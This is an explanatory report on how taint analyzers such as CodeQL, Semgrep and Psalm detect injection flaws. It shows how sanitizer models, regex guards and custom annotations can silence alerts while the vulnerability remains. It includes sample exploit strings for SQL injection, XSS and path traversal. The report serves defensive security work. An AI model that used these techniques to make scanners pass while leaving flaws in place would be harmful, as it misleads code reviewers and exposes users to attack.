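# Injection fixes that silence taint analyzers without removing the vulnerability

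## How taint analysis finds an injection flaw

Injection is a class of software vulnerability in which a program builds code from text that comes partly from an outsider, and the system that runs the code reads some of the outsider's text as instructions. The code can be a database query, an operating system command or a web page. The best-known kind, SQL injection, is named after SQL, the language programs use to query databases. PHP's *Is_Literal*, a proposal to change the PHP language, notes that injection headed the 2010, 2013 and 2017 editions of the OWASP Top 10, a ranking of web security risks.

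Taint analysis is one way to find injection flaws before an attacker does. An analyzer reads a program's source code without running it, works out where untrusted data can travel, and raises an *alert* when that data can reach a dangerous operation. Programmers then change the code and run the analyzer again (a *re-scan*). The flaw sometimes remains even when the alert is gone, though programmers tend to assume that they have fixed it.

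### An order page with a flaw

Take a shop's order page, written in PHP, a common language for web servers:

```php
1  <?php // orders.php
2  $db     = mysqli_connect('localhost', 'shop', 'secret', 'shop');
3  $id     = $_GET['id'];
4  $sql    = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " . $id;
5  $result = mysqli_query($db, $sql);
```

When a visitor opens `orders.php?id=17`, PHP stores the text `17` in the request parameter `$_GET['id']`. Line 4 appends that text to a fixed string (the dot joins strings in PHP), so the database receives `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = 17`, with no quotation marks around the value.

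The visitor doesn't have to send a number. If the parameter is `17 OR 1=1`, the database receives `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = 17 OR 1=1`. That condition is true of every row, so the query returns everybody's orders. The programmer meant the parameter to be a value to compare with `id`, but the finished string doesn't show which characters came from the programmer and which from the visitor, so the database treats `OR` as an operator.

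### Following the value

The request parameter is a *source*, a place where untrusted data enters the program. The call to `mysqli_query` is a *sink*, an operation that is dangerous with untrusted data. Data from a source is *tainted*, and the taint spreads by *propagation*. When line 4 builds `$sql` from `$id`, `$sql` becomes tainted too. In Semgrep, an analyzer whose users can write their own rules, taint passes through assignments, operators and function calls by default. Other kinds of propagation need their own rules, such as a rule that the C function `strcpy` copies taint from its second argument to its first.

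Two kinds of code can make the data safe along the way. A *sanitizer* is a function that is supposed to change data so that it is safe at a sink. A *validator* is a check that lets data through unchanged only if it looks safe. SonarSource's *The security analyzer detects more vulnerabilities by making a clear distinction* describes an engine that used to treat the two alike. If a program escaped a request parameter, stored the result in a new variable, and then built a query from the original variable, the engine counted both variables as safe and reported nothing. Treating the original as safe is reasonable after a validator, which has checked that value, but wrong after a sanitizer, which produces a clean copy and leaves the original unsafe. When SonarSource corrected this, it warned customers that the analyzer would probably report new vulnerabilities in old code.

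A *barrier* is a point where an analyzer stops following the data because it treats the data as made safe by a sanitizer or validator. The term comes from CodeQL, GitHub's analyzer, in which queries define sources, sinks and, optionally, barriers, which GitHub says restrict the data flow.

The analyzer works on a graph, which GitHub's *About data flow analysis* describes. Each node stands for a program element that carries a value at run time, such as a variable or an expression, and each edge records that data may pass from one node to another. The expression `x || y`, for example, has its own node, with edges from `x` and `y` because it may evaluate to either. Ordinary data flow analysis includes only steps that preserve a value, so in `y = x + 1` it stops at `x`. Taint tracking adds an edge from `x` to `y`, because whoever controls `x` still influences `y`. On the order page, taint tracking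 needs an edge for joining strings, because `$sql` is a different string from `$id`. Without that edge, the analysis would stop on line 4.

Finding flaws is then a search through the graph. Static Analyzer Factory's *Taint Analysis* sets out the procedure of one analyzer, which is typical:

1. Mark the source nodes.
2. Mark the sink nodes.
3. Mark the sanitizer nodes, if there are any.
4. Search outward from the sources along the edges, abandoning any path that runs into a sanitizer.
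5. Report each sink that the search reaches, with the path that led there.

Let *S* be the set of sources, *K* the set of sinks and *B* the set of barriers. The analyzer raises an alert at a sink *k* in *K* if the graph contains a chain of nodes *n*₀, *n*₁, …, *n*ₘ such that *n*₀ is in *S*, *n*ₘ is *k*, an edge joins each node to the next, and no node in the chain is in *B*. This condition depends only on the graph and the three sets, not on what the database will do with the finished string.

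For the order page the chain exists, and the alert comes to this:

```
SQL injection at orders.php:5
  line 3   $_GET['id']                source
  line 3   $id                        assignment
  line 4   "SELECT ... id = " . $id   strings joined
  line 4   $sql                       assignment
  line 5   mysqli_query($db, $sql)    sink
```

Real traces run longer. Psalm's *Security Analysis*, the manual of an analyzer for PHP, shows a twelve-step trace for a script of under ten lines that greets a visitor by name. The search also often has to cross functions and files. Campbell, in *What is 'taint analysis' and why do I care?*, walks through a test program that puts user data into a collection in one method and takes it out in a different file before passing it to the database. A person reading either file alone would have little reason to worry. When several paths lead to the same sink,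 Semgrep prints only one, and the next appears after somebody has dealt with the first.

### A patch that ends the alert

A programmer who gets this alert might search for how to make a string safe for MySQL and find `mysqli_real_escape_string`. The manual page, PHP's *mysqli::real_escape_string*, presents it as a way to escape the special characters in text that is bound for a query. That sounds like the right tool. The patch changes one line:

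```php
4  $sql = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " . mysqli_real_escape_string($db, $id);
```

An analyzer that models this function as a SQL sanitizer treats the call as a barrier on the only path to the sink. Its search starts at `$_GET['id']` and stops at the call, so the re-scan reports nothing.

The query is still open to attack.

Modeling the function this way is common. SonarSource uses it as an example of a SQL injection sanitizer, explaining that it returns a safe version of its argument (in SonarSource's example, the value is inside quotation marks). PHP's *Is_Literal* shows almost the same line as the patched one, labels it insecure, and says that taint checking would wrongly accept it. When its author ran Psalm on the line at the strictest setting with taint analysis on, Psalm reported no problem. An older page of the Psalm documentation listed nearly the same query under "Limitations",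 as an example of the escaping mistakes that taint analysis relies on programmers to avoid.

Psalm's current manual lists this pattern among those the tool now reports, though the tool still accepts an escaped value when the relevant part of the query isn't visible to it. Whether a warning disappears after this patch therefore depends on the analyzer and its rules, and a team can't assume that its own analyzer behaves like the newest Psalm.

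### Four reasons an alert disappears

In the best case, **the flaw was removed**. On the order page, a programmer could use a *prepared statement*, sending the database `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ?` and supplying the value separately so that it never becomes part of the SQL text. Converting the parameter to an integer would also work, since an integer can't contain `OR 1=1`.

An alert can also disappear because **a barrier now stops the path**, as in the patch above. The barrier may be part of a real repair, since many escaping functions do protect the place where programmers use them. But the analyzer stops searching at the barrier and reports no flaw on that path, whether or not the function protects that sink. If it doesn't, the result is a *silenced alert*, one that has disappeared although the vulnerability remains. This report is about fixes that silence alerts in this way.

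A warning can also disappear because **the analyzer lost the flow**, meaning that the path from source to sink still exists but the analyzer can no longer follow it. This can happen by accident. In *Finding Injection Vulnerabilities*, a talk on the taint checks of the Clang Static Analyzer for C and C++, Krupp (2026) shows a program that reads a filename from the user, appends it to the command `/bin/cat` and has the operating system run the result. After reading the filename and before running the command, the program prints the filename with `printf`. In its default mode, the analyzer discards the taint on data passed to a function if it cannot inspect the function's code and has no rule for it, so the `printf` call removes the taint and the warning disappears. A PHP programmer found a similar gap in SonarSource's engine, where a call to `stripslashes()`, a function that removes backslashes,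 was enough to hide a SQL injection. SonarSource's *PHP SQL Injection False Negative* explains that the engine was configured to carry taint through that function only for cross-site scripting (injection into web pages), which SonarSource called its own mistake.

Finally, **somebody suppressed the alert**. Psalm offers a comment that stops taint tracking at a statement, a setting that turns off a type of issue across a project, a list of files to ignore, and a *baseline*, which records existing alerts so that only new ones appear. On GitHub, a person can dismiss an alert by hand, and there are legitimate reasons to do so. Since August 2026, according to GitHub's *Code scanning adds a mitigated alert dismissal reason* (2026), one available reason is that the vulnerability remains in the code but something outside it, such as a firewall, reduces the risk.

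All four look alike on a dashboard that counts open alerts, because each lowers the number by one. GitHub's *Resolving code scanning alerts* confirms that a dismissed alert drops out of the count of current alerts, just as a fixed one does. The dismissed alert moves to a list of closed alerts with the reason for closing it, so anyone who opens that list can usually identify the suppressions. The other three are harder to tell apart. A new commit to a pull request (a proposed change) triggers a re-scan, and GitHub says the alert closes if the change fixes the problem. However, the scan can establish only whether the analyzer still produces the alert.

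GitHub can count an alert as "fixed" even though the vulnerable code hasn't changed. This happens with one of its add-ons, which dismisses alerts that programmers have marked with a suppression comment in the code. GitHub identifies an alert by a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the line it sits on, so writing the comment on that line changes the hash. According to the add-on's documentation on the software index ecosyste.ms, the original alert then counts as "fixed" and a new one appears, which the add-on dismisses.

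### Why analyzers accept missed flaws

To catch every flaw, an analyzer would have to assume the worst whenever it was uncertain, which is often. The source code of library functions may be unavailable, some calls have no fixed target until the program runs, and two variables can refer to the same data, so that a write through one changes the other. Precise analysis can also take a lot of time and memory. *Practical Type-Based Taint Checking and Inference (Extended Version)* (Karimipour, Das and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis that needed more than three hours and 153 GB of memory for the Java standard library. Assuming the worst takes little computation but produces many false alarms. An earlier Java checker treated everything returned by an unannotated library function as tainted, and Karimipour and colleagues found that this produced too many false alarms for the checker to be usable.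 Their own tool assumes that such a function returns tainted data only if it received some. They concede that this can miss flaws in theory, but report very little loss in their tests.

Krupp's talk presents the same choice as a setting with three options. When the Clang analyzer meets a function it can't inspect, it can *forget* the taint on data the function might have altered (the default), *keep* the taint where it was, or *spread* it from any tainted argument to all the others and to the result. Keeping the taint is enough to restore the warning that disappeared after the `printf` call. Spreading it catches further cases, such as a function that copies a filename from one buffer to another, but also raises alarms about paths that data could never take. Krupp thinks the extra coverage may justify those false alarms for a security analyst, though a programmer who only wants to merge a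 change might well disagree.

Practical analyzers also mostly ignore indirect flows, in which tainted data controls which branch of the program runs but doesn't itself move into the result. Karimipour and colleagues do the same.

Sanitizer models keep an analyzer from reporting every correctly escaped query in a program, which would soon teach its users to ignore its alerts. But they also suppress the alert whenever a function listed as a sanitizer appears on the path, as one does on line 4 of the order page.

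## How an analyzer decides that a function makes data safe

A taint search stops at barriers, so its result depends on what the analyzer counts as a barrier. The analyzer's developers decide most of this in advance by writing *sanitizer models*, which are rules that treat a given function, pattern or check as a barrier. These models ship with the tool, and users can add their own. CodeQL is a convenient analyzer to study because GitHub publishes its rule library with a short description of each rule.

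### What a barrier does to the search

In GitHub's *Module SqlInjectionConfig*, which sets up the search for SQL injection in JavaScript, a barrier removes its node from the data flow graph completely. In pseudocode, a search with barriers looks like this:

```
find_alerts(sources, sinks, flaw):
    queue = sources
    seen  = {}
    while queue is not empty:
        node = remove the first node from queue
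        if node is in seen or is_barrier(node, flaw):
            continue                  # follow no edge out of this node
        add node to seen
        if node is in sinks:
            report node
        add every successor of node to queue

is_barrier(node, flaw):
    return node is a number, a date or another simple type
        or node is a call to a function listed as safe for flaw
        or node is a replacement of characters listed for flaw
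        or node sits on a branch that a recognized check protects
```

Suppose the list for SQL injection contains `mysqli_real_escape_string`. On the patched order page, where the escaped value still lands in the query without quotation marks, the search goes as follows:

```
node                                   is_barrier?    search
$_GET['id']                            no             continues
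$id                                    no             continues
mysqli_real_escape_string($db, $id)    yes (listed)   stops
"SELECT ... id = " . escaped value                    never reached
$sql                                                  never reached
mysqli_query($db, $sql)                               never reached
```

The function `is_barrier` has two inputs, a node and a type of flaw. The text of the query is not among them, so these two lines get the same treatment:

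```php
$sql = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " . mysqli_real_escape_string($db, $id);
$sql = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = '" . mysqli_real_escape_string($db, $name) . "'";
```

The second line is a normal use of the function, with quotation marks around the value. The first is open to attack.

Converting the parameter to an integer would also stop the search, in this case for a good reason. GitHub's *Class SimpleTypeSanitizer*, part of the Java library, treats numbers and other simple types, including dates and UUIDs (standard identifiers), as safe on the grounds that they are unlikely to carry taint.

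### Listed functions and suggestive names

The simplest models identify a sanitizer by its function name. For JavaScript, GitHub's *Module Shared* counts a call to `encodeURI`, `encodeURIComponent` or `escape` as a sanitizer for cross-site scripting (XSS). All three turn `<` into `%3C`, which keeps an attacker from opening a new HTML tag.

Some of these models also depend on how the program makes the call. The same JavaScript module accepts the library `serialize-javascript` unless its `unsafe` option is on. For path traversal in Go, where an attacker uses `..` to leave the intended directory, GitHub's *Module TaintedPath* accepts the standard function `filepath.Clean` in the form `filepath.Clean("/" + e)`. The slash is needed because `Clean` removes leading `..` steps from a path that begins at the root but keeps them in a relative path.

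A list of standard functions can't include the helpers that programmers write themselves, and CodeQL recognizes some of those by name. GitHub's *Module RegExpInjection* deals with programs that build a regular expression (a search pattern for text) from user input. It treats a call as a sanitizer if the function's name suggests that it escapes regular expression special characters. A function called `escapeRegExp` probably does escape them, but CodeQL would still treat it as a sanitizer if its code were wrong.

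Names also matter in java/sensitive-log, a query that looks for secrets written to log files rather than for injection. Since GitHub's *CodeQL 2.25.4* (2026), released in May, it has treated any method call whose name contains "encrypt", "hash" or "digest" as making data safe. As described, the rule would accept a method called `encryptIfEnabled` even in an installation where encryption is switched off.

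### The shape of a replacement

Programmers also escape text by hand, replacing dangerous characters with harmless ones. CodeQL recognizes such code by its form. For JavaScript, GitHub's *Class Shared::MetacharEscapeSanitizer* accepts a global replacement (one that changes every occurrence, not only the first) if its regular expression involves `<`, `'` or `"`. Any one of the three is enough. This line therefore qualifies:

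```javascript
comment = comment.replace(/'/g, "");
```

The function removes only single quotes. If the program then places the comment between two HTML tags, an attacker can send `<img src=x onerror=alert(1)>`, which contains no quotes, and the browser will run the script. The analyzer doesn't report this vulnerability because it has already stopped following the path.

Identifying a string replacement also involves some guesswork, because JavaScript variables have no declared types and the analyzer often can't be sure that an object with a `replace` method is a string. GitHub's *Class StringReplaceCall* includes any call to a method named `replace` if the call has exactly two arguments or if local data flow suggests that the object may be a string.

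The Go library is similarly permissive, and its documentation is more explicit about this. GitHub's *Class SharedXss::MetacharEscapeSanitizer* accepts a regular-expression replacement that involves an HTML special character, or a call to an escape function. GitHub explains there that its cross-site scripting queries don't judge whether a sanitizer is correct or complete, and therefore end the taint at every such call.

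GitHub has a separate query that looks for weak escaping in JavaScript. Its manual page, *Incomplete string escaping or encoding*, describes hand-written escaping with `replace` as "notoriously error-prone".

### A check on a branch

Validators need a different mechanism because a check doesn't change the value. The value is acceptable only in code that runs after the check has succeeded. CodeQL calls such a check a *guard*, and GitHub's *Module DataFlow::BarrierGuard* converts a guard into a set of barrier nodes, which are the places where the program uses the value after it has passed the check.

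The programmer of the order page might try a guard instead of escaping:

```php
if (preg_match('/[0-9]+/', $id)) {
    $sql    = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " . $id;
    $result = mysqli_query($db, $sql);
}
```

The pattern matches any text that contains at least one digit, so `17 OR 1=1` passes the check and the attack succeeds. The pattern `/^[0-9]+$/`, which is anchored at both ends, would have rejected it. An analyzer that accepts any successful match as a guard will treat `$id` as safe inside the braces, whichever pattern is used.

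CodeQL's Go library treats an untrusted web address as safe once it matches a regular expression, whatever that expression is. GitHub's *Predicate regexpFunctionChecksExpr* describes this rule as "overapproximate" and explains that the library does not check whether the regular expression is correct. The rule records which expression the program checked and on which branch.

The Go rules for path traversal also accept a regular-expression match, along with several narrower guards. These include a test that the path doesn't contain `..` and the standard function `filepath.IsLocal`, which reports whether a path stays inside its starting directory. The rules also accept `strings.HasPrefix`, which tests how the path begins. It is easy to misuse because a path such as `/srv/files/../../etc/passwd` begins with `/srv/files/` but leads to the system's list of user accounts.

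### Whether CodeQL reads the regular expression

For Java, what CodeQL treats as making data safe depends on the query. Several recent changes concern java/ssrf, which detects *server-side request forgery*, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request to an address the attacker chooses. In November 2025, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.23.5 adds support for Swift 6.2, new Java queries* (2025) announced that calls to `String.matches` would count as sanitizers for this query. GitHub's January release notes, *CodeQL 2.24.0* (2026), describe a sanitizer that removes java/ssrf alerts when a program uses a regular expression to check that the value is safe.

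In February, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.24.2* (2026) added support for more ways of matching a string, including `@Pattern`, a Java annotation that specifies the pattern a field or parameter must match. In May, version 2.25.4 extended the same treatment to java/trust-boundary-violation, a query for untrusted data that a program stores in a user's session, where later code may treat it as trusted.

For these two queries, the notes don't mention any property that the pattern must have. As documented, then, this check is enough to end a java/ssrf alert:

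```java
if (url.matches("https?://.*")) { fetch(url); }
```

It accepts nearly every web address, including those of machines inside the company's network, which are the usual targets of this attack.

Other Java queries do take the content into account. In the log injection query, which looks for places where an attacker could forge log entries by sending line breaks, the regular expression has to rule out line breaks. For path injection (CodeQL's name for path traversal), GitHub's changelog for the Java library lists calls to `matches`, `replace` and `replaceAll` that ensure the path has no `/`, `\` or `..`, so a check against `.*` wouldn't fit that description.

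Supporting the `@Pattern` annotation in the path injection query took two attempts. The February notes already listed java/path-injection among the queries that recognized it, but GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.1* (2026) announced the same thing again in July. The earlier version had a bug for this query, according to *Java: fix @Pattern sanitization for java/path-injection* (2026), a code change proposed by CodeQL contributor owen-mc. The fix went into the code that handles directory characters, so the content of the pattern presumably matters for this query too.

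In GitHub's *Class RegexMatch*, a method call counts as a match when it returns true, while an annotation counts as a match if it is present. But an annotation does nothing at run time until a validation framework reads and enforces it. If nobody has set up that framework for the class, the program never performs the check, but the analyzer assumes that it did.

CodeQL has more functions for examining regular expressions in JavaScript. GitHub documents some that test whether an expression has anchors at both ends, whether it can match every occurrence of a given character, and whether it works as a general-purpose sanitizer for strings that match or fail to match it. An analyzer can therefore examine a regular expression in some depth, but the Go rules for web addresses and the JavaScript rule for replacements show that CodeQL's developers often use simpler checks.

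### Sanitizer kinds

In the pseudocode, `is_barrier` takes the type of flaw as an argument because a function that makes text safe for one language may do nothing for another. Analyzers therefore label each sanitizer with a *kind*, the sort of danger it removes. GitHub's *Module Sanitizers* lists separate classes in CodeQL's C# library for text that counts as HTML-encoded or URL-encoded. In Python, a sanitizer model can have a kind such as `code-injection`, which GitHub's *Class CodeInjection::SanitizerFromModel* uses in the code injection query.

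Kinds prevent some bad mistakes. If the order page also printed `$id` in a heading, escaping it for SQL wouldn't end the cross-site scripting alert, because `mysqli_real_escape_string` isn't on the list of HTML sanitizers. A recent correction to the Ruby library had the same purpose. It concerned `Shellwords.escape`, which prepares text for use in a shell command. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.24.3 adds Java 26 support and other improvements* (2026) reports that the analyzer now treats this function as a sanitizer for command injection only, and follows taint through it for every other query. The wording implies that earlier versions stopped tracking taint at that call, even when the program later put the text in a web page.

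But a kind covers a whole language, and a value can appear in many positions within it. GitHub's *Module SQL* defines a SQL sanitizer as something that makes a string safe to embed in a SQL command. The value could appear there inside quotation marks, as a bare number, or as the name of the column to sort by. `mysqli_real_escape_string` protects only a value inside quotation marks, but an analyzer with a single SQL kind treats it as protection in every position, so the patched order page passes.

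HTML has the same problem. `encodeURI` counts as a sanitizer for cross-site scripting, but it leaves single quotes, equals signs and parentheses unchanged. Suppose a page contains `<a href='VALUE'>` and the program passes the value through `encodeURI` first. An attacker who sends `x'onmouseover='alert(1)` gets this:

```html
<a href='x'onmouseover='alert(1)'>
```

The value closes the attribute and adds a new one, which runs a script when somebody moves the mouse over the link. This attack would fail if the attribute were in double quotes, because `encodeURI` encodes double quotes.

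CodeQL has some finer rules. Its JavaScript library has a guard that tests for quotes and is meant for strings inside an HTML attribute. For request forgery in Java, GitHub's *Class HostnameSanitizingPrefix* considers the fixed text before the untrusted value. The prefix in `"https://api.example.com/" + input` counts as sanitizing because the slash after the host name stops the input from changing which machine the server contacts. The prefix in `"https://" + input` doesn't count because the input can still determine the host.

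Analyzing the order page correctly requires a rule like this, which considers the text around the value. Psalm's newer check for unquoted escapes also considers that text, but only where the relevant part of the query is available to Psalm. Programs often assemble a query across several functions, so the quotation marks may be far from the escaping call.

Two queries in the same analyzer can treat a function differently. In GitHub's *CodeQL library for JavaScript/TypeScript*, a call to `JSON.stringify` counts as a sanitizer for code injection. GitHub's *Module ImproperCodeSanitization*, which is part of a separate query for programs that build code from strings, treats the same call as suspect.

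### The case for generous rules

Perl's *taint mode* has long treated any pattern match as proof of safety. It marks outside data while the program runs and blocks marked data from dangerous operations such as shell commands. The standard way to clear the mark is to match the data against a regular expression and take the part that the parentheses captured. Perl doesn't check whether the expression excludes dangerous text. Its manual explains that Perl assumes the programmer knew what they were doing when they wrote the pattern. The pattern `/(.*)/s` captures any text, so it can clear the mark from any value.

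Ruby used to mark objects as tainted too, and a program could clear the mark by calling `untaint`, without having to match the data against a pattern. Ruby 2.7 made the marks ineffective in 2019, and Ruby 3.2 removed the tainting methods in 2022.

Perl's approach at least made the programmer do something deliberate. Static analyzers are designed to accept more code as safe for a different reason, which is to reduce false alarms. GitHub cites this reason repeatedly in its release notes, including for accepting `String.matches` in java/ssrf and for the changes to java/trust-boundary-violation and java/sensitive-log. Gaps in the models also cause false alarms. *Add missing string replacement sanitizers to log-injection and string-break* (owen-mc, 2023) added Go's `strings.Replacer`, a standard tool for making several replacements at once, to the sanitizers for two queries.

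Some programs check a web address against a pattern of permitted hosts before fetching it. Without a rule for regular expressions, the analyzer would raise an alert on every such program, including the careful ones. With a stricter rule, it would have to decide whether the pattern is right. For request forgery, this depends on which hosts the company trusts, and the source code doesn't contain that information. Most people who write such a check probably mean to restrict something, so assuming that the check works will usually give the right answer.

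The argument is weaker for useless patterns. You don't need to know a company's network to see that `.*` restricts nothing, and CodeQL's path injection rules already look for particular characters. The argument is also weaker when somebody wrote the check in response to an alert. A check that was already in the code came from a programmer who was thinking about the data, but a patch may contain one because it made the alert disappear, which would make its presence much weaker evidence that it works.

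### Models that turned out to be wrong

In January 2025, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.20.1* (2025) added Java's `File.getName()` to the sanitizers for path injection. The method returns the last component of a path, so `../../etc/passwd` becomes `passwd`, which looks like a complete defense. A program could use it like this:

```java
File target = new File("/srv/uploads", new File(name).getName());
```

But if `name` is `..`, the last component is also `..`, so `target` is the directory above the uploads. An attacker can go up only one level this way, so the flaw is narrower than ordinary path traversal, but it could still matter if the program lists or deletes `target`.

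Somebody reported the missed alert in 2026. The proposed correction, owen-mc's *Java: Fix File.getName() path sanitizer* (2026), made the method a partial sanitizer, so the program must also check that the result contains no `..` component. The change removed one row from a file of barrier models and added a vulnerable example to the test suite. The old test program evidently lacked that case.

The correction reached users in August 2026 with GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.2 adds Swift 6.3.3 and Kotlin 2.4.10 support* (2026), about nineteen months after the original rule. The same release stopped treating Go's `filepath.Rel` as a sanitizer for path injection and for *zip slip*, a form of path traversal through file names inside an archive. `Rel` computes a relative path from one location to another, and the result can begin with `..`. The release also stopped treating the C# property `RawUrl` as a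 sanitizer for redirects to untrusted addresses, because the property contains the request line in its original, unnormalized form.

GitHub warned that each of the three changes may lead to more results, and it deploys new versions automatically to people who use code scanning on its website. A team that cleared a path injection alert in 2025 by calling `getName()` could therefore see the alert return in August 2026, even if its code had not changed.

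A rule that is too generous is hard to notice because it produces no alert. Programmers report the false alarms from a rule that is too strict, but nobody reports a missing alert unless they find the flaw another way and ask why the analyzer missed it.

### Tests with faulty sanitizers

Benchmarks could expose these errors if they included sanitizers that don't work. SecuriBench Micro, a suite of small Java web programs from Stanford, has a group of sanitizer tests, including one with a deliberately buggy escaping function. These tests have had little influence on how people compare tools. The developers of FlowDroid, an analyzer for Android apps, published widely cited results on the suite in 2014, but marked the sanitizer group as not applicable and left it out of the total.

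We couldn't conclude much from a good score on that group, because the test programs define their own cleaning functions, which aren't on any analyzer's built-in list. An analyzer will follow the taint through an unlisted function and report a flaw whether the function is buggy or correct, even though only the buggy version has one. The opposite problem occurs on the order page, where the analyzer recognizes the function but the function doesn't help.

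The much larger Software Assurance Reference Dataset from NIST, the US standards institute, comes closer to that. It has more than 450,000 buggy programs in five languages, according to Black (2025). Many of its PHP programs combine a separately chosen source, sanitization step, form of data flow, context and sink, which NIST lists for each case. One program filters a request parameter as an email address, puts backslashes in front of quotation marks and two other characters, and places the result in an HTML parameter. Because the sanitization and the context vary independently, a standard PHP function can appear with a position that it doesn't protect. For this purpose, a tester would have to score those mismatched pairs separately, because an overall detection rate would mix them with programs that have no real sanitizer.

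## Custom sanitizer annotations

Suppose the shop has moved its escaping into a helper called `escape_sql`, which puts a backslash before every quotation mark and backslash in a string. The helper isn't on the analyzer's built-in list, so the analyzer may report every query that uses it, including the correct ones. The programmer can prevent this with a *custom sanitizer annotation*, a sanitizer model that the analyzer's user adds. It works like a built-in model, so the search stops at the helper.

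### The same helper in three analyzers

Until April 2026, adding a barrier to CodeQL meant writing code in CodeQL's own query language. GitHub's *CodeQL now supports sanitizers and validators in models-as-data* announced an easier way, available from version 2.25.2, in which the user adds a row to a YAML file (a common text format for settings). PHP isn't among the languages it covers, so the helper here belongs to a back-office program in C:

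```c
void escape_sql(char *out, const char *in);  /* writes an escaped copy of in to out */
```

This file declares it safe:

```yaml
extensions:
  - addsTo:
      pack: codeql/cpp-all
      extensible: barrierModel
    data:
      - ["", "", False, "escape_sql", "", "", "Argument[*0]", "sql-injection", "manual"]
```

The nine values follow the format in GitHub's *Customizing library models for C and C++*:

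| Column | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `namespace` | empty | the function is in no namespace |
| `type` | empty | it isn't a method of a class |
| `subtypes` | `False` | the row doesn't extend to overriding methods |
| `name` | `escape_sql` | the function's name |
| `signature` | empty | any parameter types will match |
| `ext` | empty | users leave this blank |
| `output` | `Argument[*0]` | the text that the first argument points to is safe after the call |
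| `kind` | `sql-injection` | the type of flaw it is safe from |
| `provenance` | `manual` | where the row came from |

GitHub's example row marks MySQL's C function `mysql_real_escape_string` as a barrier for `sql-injection`. The sample query beside it has quotation marks around the value, but the row has no column for the sink context, where that condition would be recorded.

Validators go in a similar table called `barrierGuardModel`. Each row specifies which argument the function checks and which result, such as `true`, means the argument is safe.

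In Semgrep, the declaration is part of a rule. For a PHP version of the helper that returns the escaped text, the user adds two lines:

```yaml
pattern-sanitizers:
  - pattern: escape_sql(...)
```

Semgrep's *Taint analysis overview* explains that any code matching a rule's sanitizer pattern counts as sanitized. The pattern affects only the rule that contains it and covers whatever flaws that rule looks for. For a validator, the user can set the `by-side-effect` option, which makes the variable itself count as safe after the check.

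Psalm reads the declaration from a comment above the function:

```php
/** @psalm-taint-escape sql */
function escape_sql(string $s): string { /* ... */ }
```

A comment that marks a function as a sanitizer applies to every call to that function, but only for the kind of taint it names. The comment can also include a condition. In Psalm's example, a function escapes its text only when a second argument is true, and Psalm still reports calls where that argument is false.

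Pysa, an analyzer for Python, keeps its sanitizer declarations in separate model files. A plain `@Sanitize` removes every kind of taint that passes through a function, and Pyre's *Pysa (Static Analysis for Security)* describes how to limit it to one parameter, the return value, or a particular kind of source or sink. Snyk, a commercial tool, requires the function's full name and a sanitizer type. According to Snyk's *Custom sanitizers*, the type determines whether Snyk treats the return value or the argument as safe. For an argument, the type also determines whether this applies after any call, only on a branch where the function returned true, or only on one where it returned false.

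| Analyzer | Where the declaration goes | What it affects | Type of flaw | Checked against the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | row in a YAML file | every matching call | one per row | no |
| Semgrep | inside a rule | code matching a pattern, in that rule | whatever the rule reports | no |
| Psalm | comment above the function | every call | the kinds named | no |
| Pysa | model file | every call, or one parameter or result | all, unless narrowed | signature only |
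| Snyk | function name registered with Snyk | every call | any flow through the function | no |

According to their documentation, none of the five examines the function's body to check whether the declaration is true. Pysa comes closest, since it flags parameters in the model that don't match those in the code. psalm-plugin-laravel's *Taint Analysis Stubs*, a guide for maintainers of this Psalm add-on for the Laravel web framework, explains under "Trust model" that the add-on trusts the developer's assertion, as Psalm itself does, and that a wrong annotation leads to a missed flaw.

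### One row, four callers

Suppose the back-office program uses `escape_sql` in four places:

```c
escape_sql(safe, name);
sprintf(query, "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '%s'", safe);  /* A */

escape_sql(safe, id);
sprintf(query, "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = %s", safe);         /* B */

escape_sql(safe, column);
sprintf(query, "SELECT * FROM orders ORDER BY %s", safe);           /* C */

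escape_sql(safe, word);
sprintf(command, "grep %s orders.log", safe);                       /* D */
```

The program sends A, B and C to the database and runs D as a shell command. All four values come from outside. If CodeQL follows taint through the helper, adding the row has this effect:

| Caller | Vulnerable? | Before the row | After the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | alert | no alert |
| B | yes | alert | no alert |
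| C | yes | alert | no alert |
| D | yes | alert | alert |

The programmer who wrote the row was probably looking at A, where the alert was a false alarm. The row removes that alert and two correct ones. Only D keeps its alert, because command injection is a different kind from the one the row covers.

The row also applies to code written later. If a colleague writes `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = %s` next year and passes the value through the helper, CodeQL won't raise an alert. With no alert to dismiss, there will be no record of a decision about that query.

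It can affect other programs too, because GitHub lets users publish these files in a *model pack* for others to download. Our row has no namespace and no signature, so in another company's code it would match any free-standing function named `escape_sql`. CodeQL combines the rows from all the files it loads, so adding another file can't cancel an incorrect row.

### How a declaration goes wrong

Some declarations are false from the start, often because the function does only part of what is needed. In one of Snyk's examples, `containsJavascriptProtocol` checks whether a web address begins with `javascript:`, and the sample program redirects the visitor to any address that doesn't. Snyk's page presents the function as a sanitizer whose argument is safe if the result is false. But the result is also false for `https://evil.example`, so an attacker can still write a link that begins with the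 company's address and leads to a fake login page.

A sanitizer annotation can name too broad a kind of taint. Psalm divides its `sql` taint into `sql_in_quotes`, for text that could break out of quotation marks, and `sql_unquoted`, for text that is dangerous outside them. The built-in function `real_escape_string` removes only `sql_in_quotes`, which is how Psalm's current version catches the patched order page. If `escape_sql` were just a wrapper around `real_escape_string` and somebody added the comment `@psalm-taint-escape sql`, the comment would cover both kinds, and Psalm would miss the flaw that it reports when the program calls the built-in function directly. Naming `sql_in_quotes` in the comment would fit the wrapper better.

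Psalm also has shorthand for large groups of taint kinds. Psalm's *Custom Taint Sources* explains that `@psalm-taint-escape input` covers all kinds of user input, including any the team has added to that group. A tilde, described in Psalm's *Security analysis annotations*, means every kind except those listed, even custom kinds that other annotations introduce later. An escape with a tilde could therefore cover a type of flaw the team hadn't defined when it wrote the comment.

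An annotation can also be too broad by accident. The Laravel add-on describes library functions in *stubs*, which are declarations without a body. In a stub, `@psalm-taint-escape html` on its own removes every kind of taint, so a value escaped only for HTML could go into a database query without an alert. The stub also needs a `@psalm-flow` line to keep the other kinds. Pyre's documentation warns of the same problem with a plain `@Sanitize` on an HTML escaping function, and recommends making sanitizers as specific as possible.

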